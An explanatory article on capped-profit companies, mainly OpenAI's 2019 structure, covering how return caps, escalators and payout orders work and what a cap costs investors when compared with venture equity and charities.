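# Capped-profit companies: limited investor returns between venture equity and charity

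## Venture-backed companies, charities and the space between them

A capped-profit company is a business whose investors and employees can earn money from it only up to a fixed limit. Whatever it pays out beyond that limit goes to a charity or another public purpose. OpenAI introduced the term in March 2019, when it added a profit-making arm to what had been a pure nonprofit and promised its first investors at most 100 times their money. It gave up the form in October 2025. Few companies have tried anything similar. Weiss writes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that limits on the gains of founders, investors or staff are practically unheard of among start-ups. The capped-profit company borrows from two much older forms, the venture-backed company and the charity, and most arguments about it start from what each does well.

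### Ordinary venture equity

A young technology company usually has little revenue and few assets to borrow against, so it raises money by selling shares, typically to a venture capital fund, which pools other people's money and invests it in many start-ups. With ordinary venture equity, the fund gets a proportional share of the company's value, with no upper limit on its gain, and can lose no more than it invested.

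The standard venture contract already contains a fixed claim alongside the unlimited one. Founders and employees hold common stock, while investors hold convertible preferred stock. Its liquidation preference entitles investors to a set sum, usually their original investment, before common stockholders receive anything. An investor can instead give up the preference, convert to common stock and take a proportional share.

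Suppose a fund pays $10 million for a fifth of a company that raises no further funding. If the company sells for $8 million, the fund takes all of it and loses $2 million. If it sells for $30 million, the fund takes back its $10 million, since a fifth would be only $6 million. Above $50 million, the fund does better by converting its shares to common stock and taking a fifth of the sale price. It would receive $200 million from a $1 billion sale and $4 billion from a $20 billion sale.

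Common stockholders, and investors who convert to common stock, are the company's residual claimants, meaning they receive what is left after all other claims are paid. Every extra dollar of value goes to them, so they have a reason to push the company to increase its value.

Most of this wealth exists only on paper until someone buys the company or it lists on a stock exchange. Weiss cites industry data for 2011 to 2023 in which the average American start-up took about five to six years from its first venture investment to a sale, and five to eight years to a listing. Many never reach either. If a fund buys twenty stakes for $10 million each and nineteen become worthless, the last must return twenty times its cost for the fund to break even. Funds therefore depend on a few very large winners, which makes a limit on returns hard to price. Even lenders to start-ups often ask for a warrant,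 an option to buy shares, so that the occasional success makes up for the defaults. Employees make a similar bet when they accept a salary below the market rate in exchange for stock.

Founders of a venture-backed company begin with full control, and investors tend to gain control as they put in more money. The lead investor in each major round usually gets a board seat, and investors often hold vetoes over large decisions well before they have a majority. By the later stages, they may hold most of the board seats.

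### The charity and its one prohibition

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its defining feature is the non-distribution constraint, a legal rule against paying its surplus to the people who control it, such as members, officers, directors or trustees. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, stress that the rule concerns paying profits out, and that nonprofits often earn more than they spend. They may also pay salaries, sometimes large ones. Jones (2025), in *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, argues that Harvard could be neither tax-exempt nor a public benefit if astronomical profits disqualified it.

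The constraint also means that a nonprofit can't finance growth in the usual way, by selling equity. It depends instead on donations, grants, loans and its own surplus, and donors get no claim on its future income. Some nonprofits rely mainly on gifts, while others, such as nonprofit hospitals, charge for services and look much like businesses. Hwang and Lund report that only 1,214 of the 6,093 hospitals in the United States are for-profit.

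An organisation becomes a nonprofit under state law, and the federal tax agency, the IRS, then decides whether its purposes qualify it as a tax-exempt charity. Exemption relieves a charity of most income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. OpenAI incorporated as a nonprofit in Delaware in December 2015 and received its exemption in 2016.

A charity has no shareholders to vote directors out or sue them, so oversight officially falls to the state attorney general. According to Hwang and Lund, that office generally lacks the money and the incentive to watch closely. The IRS looks mainly for breaches of the tax rules, and donors may not pay attention. States do sometimes intervene. In 2002, the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey negotiated a $12.5 billion sale to Wrigley, and the state stepped in to stop it after a public outcry. Hwang and Lund treat the case as a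 warning that enforcement, though rare, can destroy economic value, but a supporter of charitable control could equally see it as evidence that the oversight works.

### Why a ban on paying out profits can be worth having

Nonprofits often compete successfully with companies, even though they cannot sell shares and have weak supervisors. The best-known explanation comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann's 1980 article *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*. Markets work when buyers can compare products, agree on terms and check afterwards that the seller kept to them. Hansmann called the absence of these conditions contract failure. In a nursing home, for example, the resident may be too frail to judge the care or to complain, and an insurer often pays the bill. An owner who profits from each saving can then cut corners unnoticed. A nonprofit's managers cannot keep the savings for themselves,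 so the family has some reason to trust them. Donors are even less able to check what they are paying for, since strangers receive the services. Hansmann accepted that nonprofits may run less efficiently, but argued that in some industries the benefit of trust outweighs the inefficiency.

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned this into a small model in which the founder can be entirely selfish. The founder chooses a legal status, sells one unit of a good, and only then decides on its quality, *q*. Quality costs *c*(*q*) to produce, and each further unit of quality costs more than the last. No court can verify what the founder delivers, but the founder bears a non-cash penalty of *b* for each unit of quality cut, which might be a damaged reputation or a bad conscience.

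A for-profit founder keeps every dollar saved, and so cuts quality until the saving from one more cut just equals the non-cash cost:

*c*′(*q*) = *b*

A nonprofit founder cannot take the money out and can enjoy it only as perquisites, such as better offices or longer holidays. A dollar in that form is worth only a fraction *d* of a dollar in cash, and the condition becomes:

*d* · *c*′(*q*) = *b*

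Since saving money is now worth less to the founder, they cut quality less. With *c*(*q*) = *q*²/2, *b* = 1 and *d* = ½, for example, the for-profit founder delivers a quality of 1 and the nonprofit founder a quality of 2. The two founders have the same preferences, but the nonprofit founder has given up part of the reward for cheating, and customers who understand this will pay more.

Whether the higher price makes nonprofit status worthwhile depends on the size of the surplus. If customers in this example pay 3 more for each unit of quality they expect, the founder prefers nonprofit status only while the nonprofit's surplus is below 5. Above that, the founder loses more by taking the surplus as perquisites worth half their cost than the higher price adds. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. Their result also assumes that the founder cannot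 later convert the firm to for-profit status and collect the accumulated profits. They thought American law in 2001 made the commitment to stay nonprofit "pretty credible", though they knew of hospital conversions and some abuses.

Their account of donations follows the same logic. An unrestricted gift to a for-profit founder is just more income and doesn't change the quality the founder chooses. The same gift to a nonprofit pays for perquisites, which become less attractive the more of them the founder already has. The founder is then less tempted to save on quality, so the donation improves it.

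Contract failure theory has held up better for nonprofits that depend on donors than for those that serve customers. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, argued that contract failure explains organisations built around donors, while those built around customers solve a different problem. Hwang and Lund point to foundations that own makers of car parts and furniture, products that buyers can judge for themselves. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further and finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, arguing that it is a mistake to compare what managers of nonprofits and of for-profit companies would gain from cheating. The argument about donors is also the more relevant one for a research laboratory that starts out funded by donations.

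### Relaxing the constraint part of the way

A capped-profit company partly relaxes the non-distribution constraint. Each investor or employee has a return cap, a contractual limit on the total they can receive from their stake. The cap multiple is the return cap divided by the money invested. Holders take profits out as they would from any company until they reach the cap. Any further profits go to a charity, which is the residual claimant and is fully bound by the constraint.

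If the fund that paid $10 million for a fifth of a company had a cap multiple of 10, it would receive $100 million from the $20 billion sale, and the other $3.9 billion of its share would go to the charity. At a sale price of $400 million, the cap would make no difference, because a fifth of that is only $80 million. A cap too high to be reached leaves everyone with the same incentives as ordinary venture equity.

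Legally, the charity controls a separate business, which pays the investors. Jones traces the permission for this to 1998, when the IRS ruled that a charity could share profits with investors through a partnership, provided that the partnership was set up so that the charity went on serving the public. Until then, American tax rules had kept private investors out of charitable ventures, and nonprofit hospitals that needed capital had been pressing for a change. Jones calls the remaining constraint "watered-down" and argues that in practice it did not limit how much profit OpenAI could have distributed. If Jones is right, the tax rules did not require a cap, and OpenAI chose to promise one.

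### Profit, control and duty

Describing how far a company is "for-profit" means answering at least three separate questions: who may profit and how much, who controls the organisation, and whom its directors must serve. These roughly match Weiss's division between economic rights, control rights and choice of legal entity.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. It has ordinary shareholders and does not cap their returns. In other respects, general corporate law applies to it.

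| Form | Who may profit, and how far | Who controls | Whom directors must serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture-backed company | Founders, staff and investors, without limit | Founders and investors | The company and its shareholders |
| PBC | Founders, staff and investors, without limit | Shareholders, unless the charter gives control to someone else | Shareholders, people affected and the stated public benefit, in balance |
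| Capped-profit company (OpenAI's 2019 design) | Investors and staff up to their caps, then the charity | The charity's board | The mission, ahead of returns |
| Charity | Nobody, though staff draw salaries | A board that usually chooses its own successors | The charitable purpose |

Companies can also limit investors' control without capping their returns. Anthropic, the AI developer behind the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation (PBC) with no cap on returns. A trust with no financial stake in the company has the right to elect a growing share of its directors. OpenAI's business is now also a PBC, controlled by its original charity, and no longer caps returns.

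The difference between the first two rows is smaller than it looks in the right-hand column. Weiss points out that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation already have wide freedom to spend money on safety or ethics if they can plausibly connect it with long-term shareholder value, and that courts rarely second-guess them. A duty to balance is also fairly loose. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a PBC as a company "required to advance its stated mission", which is much firmer than a duty to weigh that mission against other things.

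Formal control does not determine how a board will use it. OpenAI's 2019 design gave the charity's board control, but Aprill, Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz observed that protecting its charitable purposes would depend on how the board members carried out their duties.

### What OpenAI said it needed in 2019

OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, set it up as a charity in 2015 so that its research would not be guided by the need for a financial return. They and other backers pledged $1 billion. According to OpenAI (2024), it received $137 million in cash donations, along with computing credits and discounts from cloud companies. By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would take far more computing power than it had planned for. OpenAI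 (2019) announced that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and in attracting and keeping staff, and that it wanted to offer staff something like start-up equity. It knew of no existing legal structure that struck "the right balance" between raising capital and serving its mission.

The later account puts the 2019 estimate at about $10 billion, more than seventy times the cash donations. OpenAI gave that figure in a post arguing for a move to conventional equity, so it had a reason to stress its need for capital, but even the vaguer "billions" of 2019 far exceeded what donors had given. In April 2023, Sutskever told a Stanford audience that remaining a nonprofit would have been preferable in a certain sense, but that the cost of data centres was the obstacle (Stanford eCorner, *Corporate Structure for AI Companies*, 2023). He said the company would become a nonprofit again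 once it had paid what it owed investors and employees.

A charity could not have sold the equity. Delaware had for years offered a form that could, the public benefit corporation (PBC), but a PBC's shareholders would have kept all the gains, however large. OpenAI expected that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe its investors and staff, and it wanted the excess to belong to the nonprofit.

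## How a capped return is calculated and paid

A capped return is the smaller of two amounts: the investor's share of what the company pays out, and the investor's return cap. Suppose the investor puts in an amount *I* for a share *s*. Let *V* be everything the company pays its owners over its whole life, whether as dividends, share buybacks or the proceeds of a sale. Ordinary venture equity pays *sV*. With a cap multiple of *k*, the investor receives:

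capped return = min(*sV*, *kI*)

The cap reduces what the investor receives only when the total payout *V* exceeds *kI*/*s*.

TechCrunch in 2019 and a later Chicago Booth podcast episode, *Profit or Purpose*, explained OpenAI's first cap using the example of a $10 million investment, which at 100x can return at most $1 billion. How much the company must pay out before the investor reaches that limit depends on the share that the $10 million bought. If it bought 10%, the investor reaches the limit when total payouts reach $10 billion.

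| Total payout (*V*) | Ordinary equity receives | Capped stake receives | Donor receives | Surplus from the capped stake to the charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 million | $5 million | 0 | 0 |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $100 million | 0 | 0 |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion | 0 | $9 billion |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | 0 | $99 billion |

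At payouts up to $10 billion, the capped investor receives the same amount as an ordinary shareholder. At $100 billion they receive a tenth of what an ordinary shareholder would, and at $1 trillion a hundredth. Someone who donated the $10 million instead would get nothing back at any payout, but the charity would keep the 10% stake and collect $100 million at a payout of $1 billion. Compared with a donation, a capped investment costs the charity all of the stake's earnings in a moderate success, but only a small share of them in an enormous one.

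The binding point depends on the price the investor paid as well as on the multiple. Dividing the investment by the share (*I*/*s*) gives the post-money valuation, the value the deal puts on the whole company once the new money is in. In Tuck School of Business' *Deal Structure Note*, an investor who pays $2 million for 40% values the company at $5 million. The cap binds when total payouts reach *k* times the post-money valuation. The investor in the table bought in at a $100 million valuation, so a 100x cap binds at $10 billion. If the same $10 million had bought only 1%, the cap would bind at $100 billion.

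On the podcast, the economist Luigi Zingales called 100x an "almost infinite return". How hard it is to reach depends on the company's valuation when the investor bought in, so a lower cap agreed in a later round can take effect later. A 10x cap agreed at a valuation of $10 billion takes effect at $100 billion, long after the investor in the table has stopped collecting returns.

Only money paid out counts toward a cap, so a high valuation doesn't bring an investor closer to it. If the company in the table paid its owners $2 billion a year, the investor would receive $200 million a year for five years and then nothing, and from the sixth year the $200 million would go to the charity. If it paid out nothing, neither would receive anything, whatever the company was worth. Investors also have no right to be paid up to the cap. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement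 of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which set the terms for members of a holding company in OpenAI's structure, the business could reinvest all its cash flow and owed its members no profit. In the 2019 design, only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts to investors and staff.

### The cap as an option held by the charity

A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a price fixed in advance, called the strike price. Someone with an option to buy a house for $300,000 gains $100,000 if the house is worth $400,000. If it is worth $250,000, they let the option lapse and gain nothing. The payoff is zero if the house is worth the strike price or less, and rises dollar for dollar with any value above it.

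The last column of the table has the same shape. The charity gets nothing from the stake until the payout reaches $10 billion, and then ten cents of every further dollar. That is the payoff of one tenth of a call option on the whole company with a strike price of $10 billion. In general, a capped stake equals ordinary equity minus *s* call options with a strike price of *kI*/*s*:

min(*sV*, *kI*) = *sV* − *s* · max(*V* − *kI*/*s*, 0)

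At a payout of $100 billion, for example, an option to buy the whole company for $10 billion would be worth $90 billion. Subtracting a tenth of that, $9 billion, from the $10 billion of ordinary equity leaves the capped investor with $1 billion. The amounts are the same as if the investor had bought ordinary shares and given the charity an option on the day of the deal, though in practice the charity never buys anything or pays a strike price.

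Treating the cap as an option lets investors price it before they know how the company will do. Thomas (2006), in *Valuation of Venture Capital Securities*, breaks the usual venture contracts down into call options and values each with the Black-Scholes formula, the standard method for pricing options. An option is worth more when the outcome is more uncertain and there is more time for the value to rise. The same 100x cap therefore costs an investor more in a risky company with a distant payoff than in a steady business. The estimate is imprecise because the formula needs an expected sale date and a figure for how much the company's value will fluctuate. Thomas accepts that several of these inputs can't be known in advance, so the two sides have to agree on assumptions.

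The same payoff can be read as a debt. In effect, the investor in the table has lent $10 million in return for a promise of $1 billion, which has no due date and can be paid only from a tenth of the company's payouts. Weiss therefore classifies holders of capped stakes as fixed claimants, like lenders. That fits an investor at or near the cap, but an investor far from the cap gains from each extra dollar, as a shareholder does.

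### Multiples, annual rates and escalators

A cap multiple takes no account of time. Investors usually compare returns by the year, and if the whole return arrives after *T* years, a multiple of *k* corresponds to an annual rate of:

*r* = *k*^(1/*T*) − 1

A 100x return is about 151% a year over five years, 58% over ten and 26% over twenty. A 10x return is about 26% a year over ten years and 12% over twenty. Earlier payments raise the annual rate.

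According to Thomas, venture capitalists value companies using a required annual return of about 50% for early-stage investments and 30% for late-stage ones. An investment growing at 50% a year reaches 100 times its starting value in a little over eleven years, and one growing at 30% takes about seventeen and a half. A 100x cap would therefore allow investors to earn the usual early-stage return if the company paid out within a decade. If the payout took twenty years, the same annual return would require a multiple of more than 3,000.

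A contract can cap the annual rate of return instead. With a limit of 20% a year, a $10 million investment could return at most $62 million after ten years, $383 million after twenty and $2.4 billion after thirty. This is stricter than a 100x cap for the first twenty-five years and looser after that. Under a fixed multiple, each year of delay lowers the investor's best possible annual return. A rate cap lets the investor's maximum payout keep growing, so the charity has to wait until investors have received a larger sum.

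A cap escalator combines the two by setting a multiple at the start and then raising the cap by a fixed percentage each year. The press reported in 2023 that OpenAI's caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, the $1 billion cap in the example would reach $2.5 billion after five years and $6.2 billion after ten, when it would bind only if the total payout reached $62 billion. An escalator that matches inflation would only preserve the cap's purchasing power. If the cap rises faster than the company grows, a cap that doesn't bind now will never bind.

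Once payments have begun, the wording of an escalator affects how much the investor can still receive. Suppose the investor has received $600 million of a $1 billion cap when a 20% increase falls due. If the percentage applies to the whole cap, the cap rises to $1.2 billion and $600 million remains. If it applies only to the unpaid $400 million, as interest on a loan would, $480 million remains.

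### What else the contract has to settle

A company can cap every investor's return at the same multiple of their investment or negotiate each cap separately. OpenAI, which negotiated separately, described its first-round cap of 100x as "commensurate with the risks in front of us" and expected later caps to be lower as the risks fell. A single cap would have given the last investor, who took the least risk, the same limit as the first. But with separate caps, an outsider who knows only the first-round cap can't work out how much the company could owe its investors in total, or when the charity will start receiving the returns above the caps.

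A cap set as a multiple of money invested does not work for employees who receive a stake as part of their pay, because they have usually invested nothing. Their contract has to give each unit a notional price or state the cap as a sum of money.

The terms of a cap must also define which receipts count toward it. Fortune (2024) wrote that a $1 million investment in OpenAI's first round could return no more than $100 million, which leaves open whether the $100 million includes the original $1 million. The difference is small at 100x, but at 2x an investor who put in $1 million would receive either $2 million in total or $3 million, consisting of $2 million in profit and the original $1 million.

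A larger problem is that a cap on an investor's stake doesn't limit what the investor earns from ordinary business with the company. A cloud provider that invests in an AI developer, for example, may also sell it computing power. Weiss calls these "alternative profit channels" and includes early access to technology among the benefits that a cap misses. A contract could try to count these benefits toward the cap, but someone would then have to put a value on early access.

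A cap has to stay with the stake when an investor sells it. If the contract instead based the cap on the latest buyer's purchase price, investors could escape any limit by trading among themselves. Suppose the investor with the $1 billion cap has already received $200 million and sells half the stake for $300 million. A new 100x cap on that price would let the buyer collect up to $30 billion. If the original cap stays with the stake, the buyer takes over half of the unpaid $800 million and can collect at most $400 million. The seller keeps the other half, so the company still pays no more than $1 billion on the whole stake. The cap also holds down the resale price, since nobody should pay more than $400 million for the right to receive $400 million unless they expect someone to raise or remove the cap.

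Under OpenAI's 2023 agreement, all economic attributes of a stake passed to the buyer in proportion to the part sold, unless the agreement provided otherwise or the company consented to different terms. Members needed the company's consent to sell. Holders of vested (fully earned) units could sell them in tender offers, which are organised sales to approved buyers. The manager decided how many units they could sell, at what price and to whom.

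### Who gets paid first

A waterfall is the agreed order in which distributions go to holders. Any company pays its creditors before its owners. Among the owners of a capped-profit company, the main choice is whether the charity receives payouts alongside investors from the start or only after they reach their caps.

The order matters more as a company raises more money. Suppose the investor in the running example is the first of three, and the charity owns the rest of the company. The second investor pays $1 billion for 20% with a 20x cap, and the third pays $10 billion for 20% with a 10x cap. The multiples fall each round, but the return caps rise from $1 billion to $20 billion and then $100 billion, because each investor puts in much more than the last. Together the three can receive up to $121 billion.

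Each new round also dilutes the earlier investors by issuing more shares. By the end, the first investor holds 6.4% and the second 16%. Because *s* is smaller, the first investor's cap binds at $15.6 billion instead of $10 billion.

| Total payout | Charity receives, if investors are paid first | Charity receives, if all share from the start |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0 | $11.8 billion |
| $100 billion | 0 | $63 billion |
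| $200 billion | $79 billion | $139 billion |
| $500 billion | $379 billion | $379 billion |
| $1 trillion | $879 billion | $879 billion |

At $500 billion and above, the order doesn't affect the totals, because all three investors have reached their caps. Below that, the charity can get most of the money or none of it, depending on the order. Both columns are consistent with a promise that everything above the caps goes to charity.

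The charity is the residual claimant in either case, and it receives all of each further dollar only after the company has paid all the caps. Every new capped round increases the total payouts needed to reach that point. If the charity comes last, the third round raises that total from $21 billion to $121 billion. If the charity shares from the start, the total rises from $100 billion to $500 billion. Escalators raise it further. If the caps grew by 20% a year on the unpaid balance, the $121 billion would increase by about $24 billion in the first year, and the company would have to pay investors more than that to reduce the balance.

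A new round can still leave the charity better off. The third investor's $10 billion adds $100 billion of claims ahead of the charity, so in a very large success the charity gains if the money raises the payout by more than $100 billion. The charity also does better than it would by selling ordinary shares. At a payout of $1 trillion, an uncapped 20% stake would take $200 billion, twice the third investor's maximum.

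### Why a participation cap is not a return cap

Ordinary venture contracts sometimes contain a similar-sounding cap. Investors with participating preferred stock take their liquidation preference first and then share what remains proportionally with the common stockholders, instead of having to choose between the two. Founders may negotiate a participation cap, which ends this sharing once investors have received a set multiple of their investment.

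Startup Company Lawyer's *Why do preferred stockholders have odd economic incentives upon a sale* (2008) gives the example of a company in which investors have paid $10 million for half the shares, with participation capped at 3x. In a sale, they receive the first $10 million and half of the rest, so a $20 million sale gives them $15 million. At $50 million, they reach the cap of $30 million, three times their investment. Between $50 million and $60 million, they still receive $30 million, and every extra dollar goes to the common stockholders. Above $60 million, they do better by converting their shares to common stock and taking half of the whole price.

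Thomas expresses the same kind of contract as a package of options, but sets the strike price for the participation cap at the cap itself, which here would be $30 million. The correct strike price is $50 million, as in Startup Company Lawyer's figures, because investors would receive only $20 million from a $30 million sale.

A participation cap limits investors far less than a return cap because they can avoid it by converting their shares. If the company in this example sells for $1 billion, the investors convert and receive $500 million, fifty times their money. Without the participation cap, they would have taken their preference before splitting the rest, and received only $5 million more. With a 3x return cap, they would receive $30 million, and the other $470 million of their half would go to the charity.

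The right to convert also changes who holds the residual claim. *Don't Go Chasing Waterfalls* (Sanga and Talley, 2023) shows that in an ordinary venture-backed company, common stockholders alone hold it when the company's value is low, and investors share it once converting is profitable for them. In a capped-profit company, by contrast, investors lose their share of the claim as payouts grow, and that share passes permanently to the charity.

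A company could turn a participation cap into a return cap by removing the right to convert. Vogt's *Things to Consider in a Preferred Stock Capital Raise* suggests that owners who want to limit dilution either remove that right or issue non-participating preferred stock. Without the right to convert, the surplus above the cap would go to the common stockholders, mostly founders and staff, so the company would still need a charity at the end of the waterfall to become a capped-profit company.

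## What a cap costs in raising money

An investor who accepts a return cap gives up profit only in the most successful outcomes. Those outcomes are rare in venture capital but supply much of the profit, so a cap that almost never limits returns can still remove most of a stake's value at the time of purchase. The company then has to sell a larger share for the same money, or find investors who want something besides the return.

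### How a few deals earn most of the money

In the largest recent sample, the investment firm StepStone analyzed 126,000 venture deals made between 2000 and 2024. According to iCapital's *Chasing Outliers*, about 3% of those deals produced nearly half of all returns, and almost half of the deals returned less than investors had put in.

Older data look similar. *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015) uses anonymous results from hundreds of funds since 1985, supplied by Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in venture funds. About 6% of the investments, holding 4.5% of the money, produced about 60% of the returns. Investments that made more than ten times their cost averaged around 20x in good funds and almost 70x in the best ones. The best funds lost money on their investments more often than the good funds did, but they stood out for the size of their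 winners, and a cap limits how much investors can earn from such winners.

Estimates of how many deals fail vary more. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) reports data from the venture firm Correlation Ventures on more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013. Almost two thirds lost money and about 4% returned more than 10x. A later update found similar results. PitchBook's *AI Megadeals and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) estimates that about 80% of investments end between a total loss and breaking even, and that fewer than 5% return 20x or more.

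A cap would matter less if investors could tell in advance which companies it would affect. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) compares real portfolios across 26,522 start-ups with random ones matched by year, industry and region, and finds that the real portfolios were no more likely to achieve very high multiples. Its measure is crude, since it divides the size of one funding round by the size of the previous one and ignores actual profits. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) does find signs of lasting skill. Investors with five earlier successes were nearly 50% more likely than average to succeed with the next deal. Most of their deals still fell short of success, so even skilled investors invest in many deals that each have a small chance of a very large gain.

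### An illustration

The following numbers are invented. An investor pays $10 million for 10% of a company with four possible final values. The expected value of the stake is the average of its payouts, weighted by their probabilities.

| Final value of company | Probability | Uncapped stake pays | With a 100x cap | With a 20x cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $100 million | 20% | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
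| $1 billion | 9% | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $50 billion | 1% | $5 billion | $1 billion | $200 million |
| **Expected value** | | **$61 million** | **$21 million** | **$13 million** |

The 100x cap applies in one case in a hundred, but it cuts the stake's expected value by about two thirds, from $61 million to $21 million, because the best outcome supplies $50 million of the uncapped value. The $40 million difference goes to the charity, so the charity gains from the cap as long as the investor still buys the stake.

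The company could make up the difference by selling a larger share for the same $10 million. With the return cap fixed at $1 billion, the share *s* that restores the original expected value, in millions of dollars, solves:

0.20 × 100*s* + 0.09 × 1,000*s* + 0.01 × 1,000 = 61

The investor would need a share of about 46%, which values the whole company at $22 million instead of $100 million. Under the 20x cap, no share is large enough, because even an investor who owned the entire company could expect only $40 million.

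If the best outcome is $5 billion instead of $50 billion, the 10% stake can pay at most $500 million, half of what the 100x cap allows. So the stake's expected value is $16 million with or without the cap.

### What the measured distributions imply

Real outcomes do not come in four sizes. Researchers often describe them with a power law, in which the chance of a return above *x* shrinks in proportion to *x*^(1−α). A lower α means more extreme winners. If the smallest possible return is *m* and α is above 2, a cap multiple of *k* removes this fraction of the expected value:

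(*k*/*m*)^(2−α) / (α − 1)

*Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) fits early-stage returns with an α of 2.05 and a minimum return of 0.35 times the investment. At those values, a 100x cap would limit the return on about one investment in 380 and remove 72% of the expected value. AngelList, a start-up investing platform, estimated α at about 2.3 from its own early-stage deals. With the same minimum return, the cap would limit the return on about one investment in 1,560 and remove 14% of the expected value.

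The small change in α makes a large difference because much of the expected value in the first case comes from returns that nobody has ever earned. The 2023 paper calls unlimited returns unrealistic and puts the highest venture returns of the previous two decades between 50x and 1,000x. If no investment can pay more than 1,000x, a 100x cap removes about 22% of the expected value at an α of 2.05 and 8% at 2.3. The cost may therefore be modest for a typical start-up. It approaches the two thirds in the illustration only when investors see a real chance of an exceptional company.

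If α is below 2, the expected return is infinite, and any cap would remove an infinite amount of it. Othman (2019) analysed thousands of AngelList deals and concluded that missing the best seed (earliest-stage) investment could in theory cost an investor an unlimited amount. He argued that seed investors would do better to put money into every credible deal. A cap would undercut that strategy, because an investor who held the best company would still miss most of its gain.

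### The least an investor will accept

An investor does not have to recover the full uncapped value to be willing to invest. They need to do at least as well as they could elsewhere at similar risk. If *M* is the expected multiple available elsewhere, and *B* is the value of any other benefit they get from the deal, the investor's participation condition is:

E[min(*sV*, *kI*)] + *B* ≥ *MI*

Here E is the expected value. As before, *s* is the share of total payouts *V*, *I* is the price paid for that share, and *k* is the cap multiple.

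If the payout in the illustration arrives after ten years and the investor could expect 10% a year elsewhere, they need an expected $25.9 million from their $10 million. The uncapped stake's expected payout is well above that, but a 100x cap reduces it to $21 million. To attract the investor, the company only has to raise the share from 10% to about 14.5%. It would have to offer the full 46% only if a rival were selling an uncapped stake with the same prospects at the original price. The cost of a cap therefore depends heavily on what competing companies offer.

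The cost of a cap also depends on what investors believe. Someone who thinks the company can never exceed $5 billion loses nothing to the 100x cap, but values the stake at $16 million and wouldn't buy it at this price anyway. A more optimistic investor, who gives the $50 billion outcome a 5% chance and thinks failure is less likely, values the stake at $261 million uncapped and $61 million capped. The cap costs this investor $200 million in expectation, but they would still buy. The investors who lose most from a cap can therefore be the most willing to accept it, as long as nobody offers them the same company without one.

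Early investors need higher multiples than later ones, partly because they face a greater risk of losing everything. If an investment either reaches its cap or pays nothing, and the investor needs to triple their money on average, the cap must be 100x when the chance of success is 3%, but only 6x when it is 50%. Early investors also buy at lower valuations, which leaves more room for growth. If the company could be worth at most $50 billion, an investor who buys at a $100 million valuation can make up to 500 times their money before dilution. One who buys at $5 billion can make at most ten times, so a 10x cap would not reduce their return.

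That last comparison assumes that the best imaginable outcome stays the same as the price rises, but expectations tend to rise too. If the later investor thinks the company could be worth $1 trillion, a stake bought at $5 billion could return 200x, and the 10x cap would take away most of that. In StepStone Group's *Venture's shifting landscape* (2026), a partner at the firm put the threshold for the top tenth of venture exits at about $1.5 billion at the start of the century and more than $10 billion by 2024, and expected OpenAI and Anthropic to list at around a trillion dollars. Value has also become more concentrated. According to PitchBook's *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report*, the ten largest American unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion) held 51.8% of all unicorn value at the end of 2025, up from 18.5% in 2022. The share was just as high in 2016, so the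 increase may be partly cyclical. While value remains this concentrated, investors have more reason to resist a cap on the leading companies.

### Who can accept a cap

A foundation can accept a capped return more easily than most investors because it might otherwise give the money away as a grant. Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation and Khosla Ventures, a conventional venture firm, were among OpenAI's first capped investors. Khosla's investment suggests that some conventional venture firms will accept a cap if it is high enough.

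Mission-minded investors may also value the money that goes to the charity. In the illustration, the 100x cap sends the charity an expected $40 million and leaves the investor $4.9 million short of what they need. An investor who valued each dollar for the charity at about 12 cents of their own money would still accept the original 10% stake.

Strategic investors have the largest *B*, so a cap may cost them very little. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture arms, in which only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones such as early access to technology. Deals that included corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023, up to mid-October. When Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 in return for a capped stake, its Azure cloud service became OpenAI's preferred platform. Fortune (2019) pointed out that some of the money might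 come back to Microsoft as cloud purchases. Five years later, Fortune judged that the technology companies then considering investing in OpenAI probably cared more about staying close to it and getting access to its technology than about the financial return.

Venture funds have less freedom, because the pension funds, endowments and other investors behind them compare them by their returns. Weiss argues that venture funds may turn down a capped stake because it is less likely to "return the fund", meaning earn back the fund's entire capital by itself. In *E9* of The Limited Partner podcast (2023), David Clark of the investment firm VenCap described the firm's data on more than 11,000 companies backed by 259 early-stage funds that started between 1986 and 2018. About 1.1% of the companies returned a whole fund, but 90% of the funds that tripled their investors' money after fees had at least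 one such company.

Whether a cap rules this out depends on the multiple and on how much of the fund goes into the company. For one stake capped at *k* times the investment to return the whole fund, the fund must put at least 1/*k* of its capital into it, which is 1% at 100x, 5% at 20x and 20% at 5x. A fund that splits its money evenly among 40 companies puts 2.5% into each. One success could then return up to 2.5 times the fund with a 100x cap, but only half the fund with a 20x cap. Weiss's objection is therefore much stronger against low caps than against OpenAI's first cap. Even at 100x, though, the fund would give up the most extreme results. The best company in VenCap's data returned 27 times the fund that backed it, and a 2.5% holding would need a return of 1,080x to match that.

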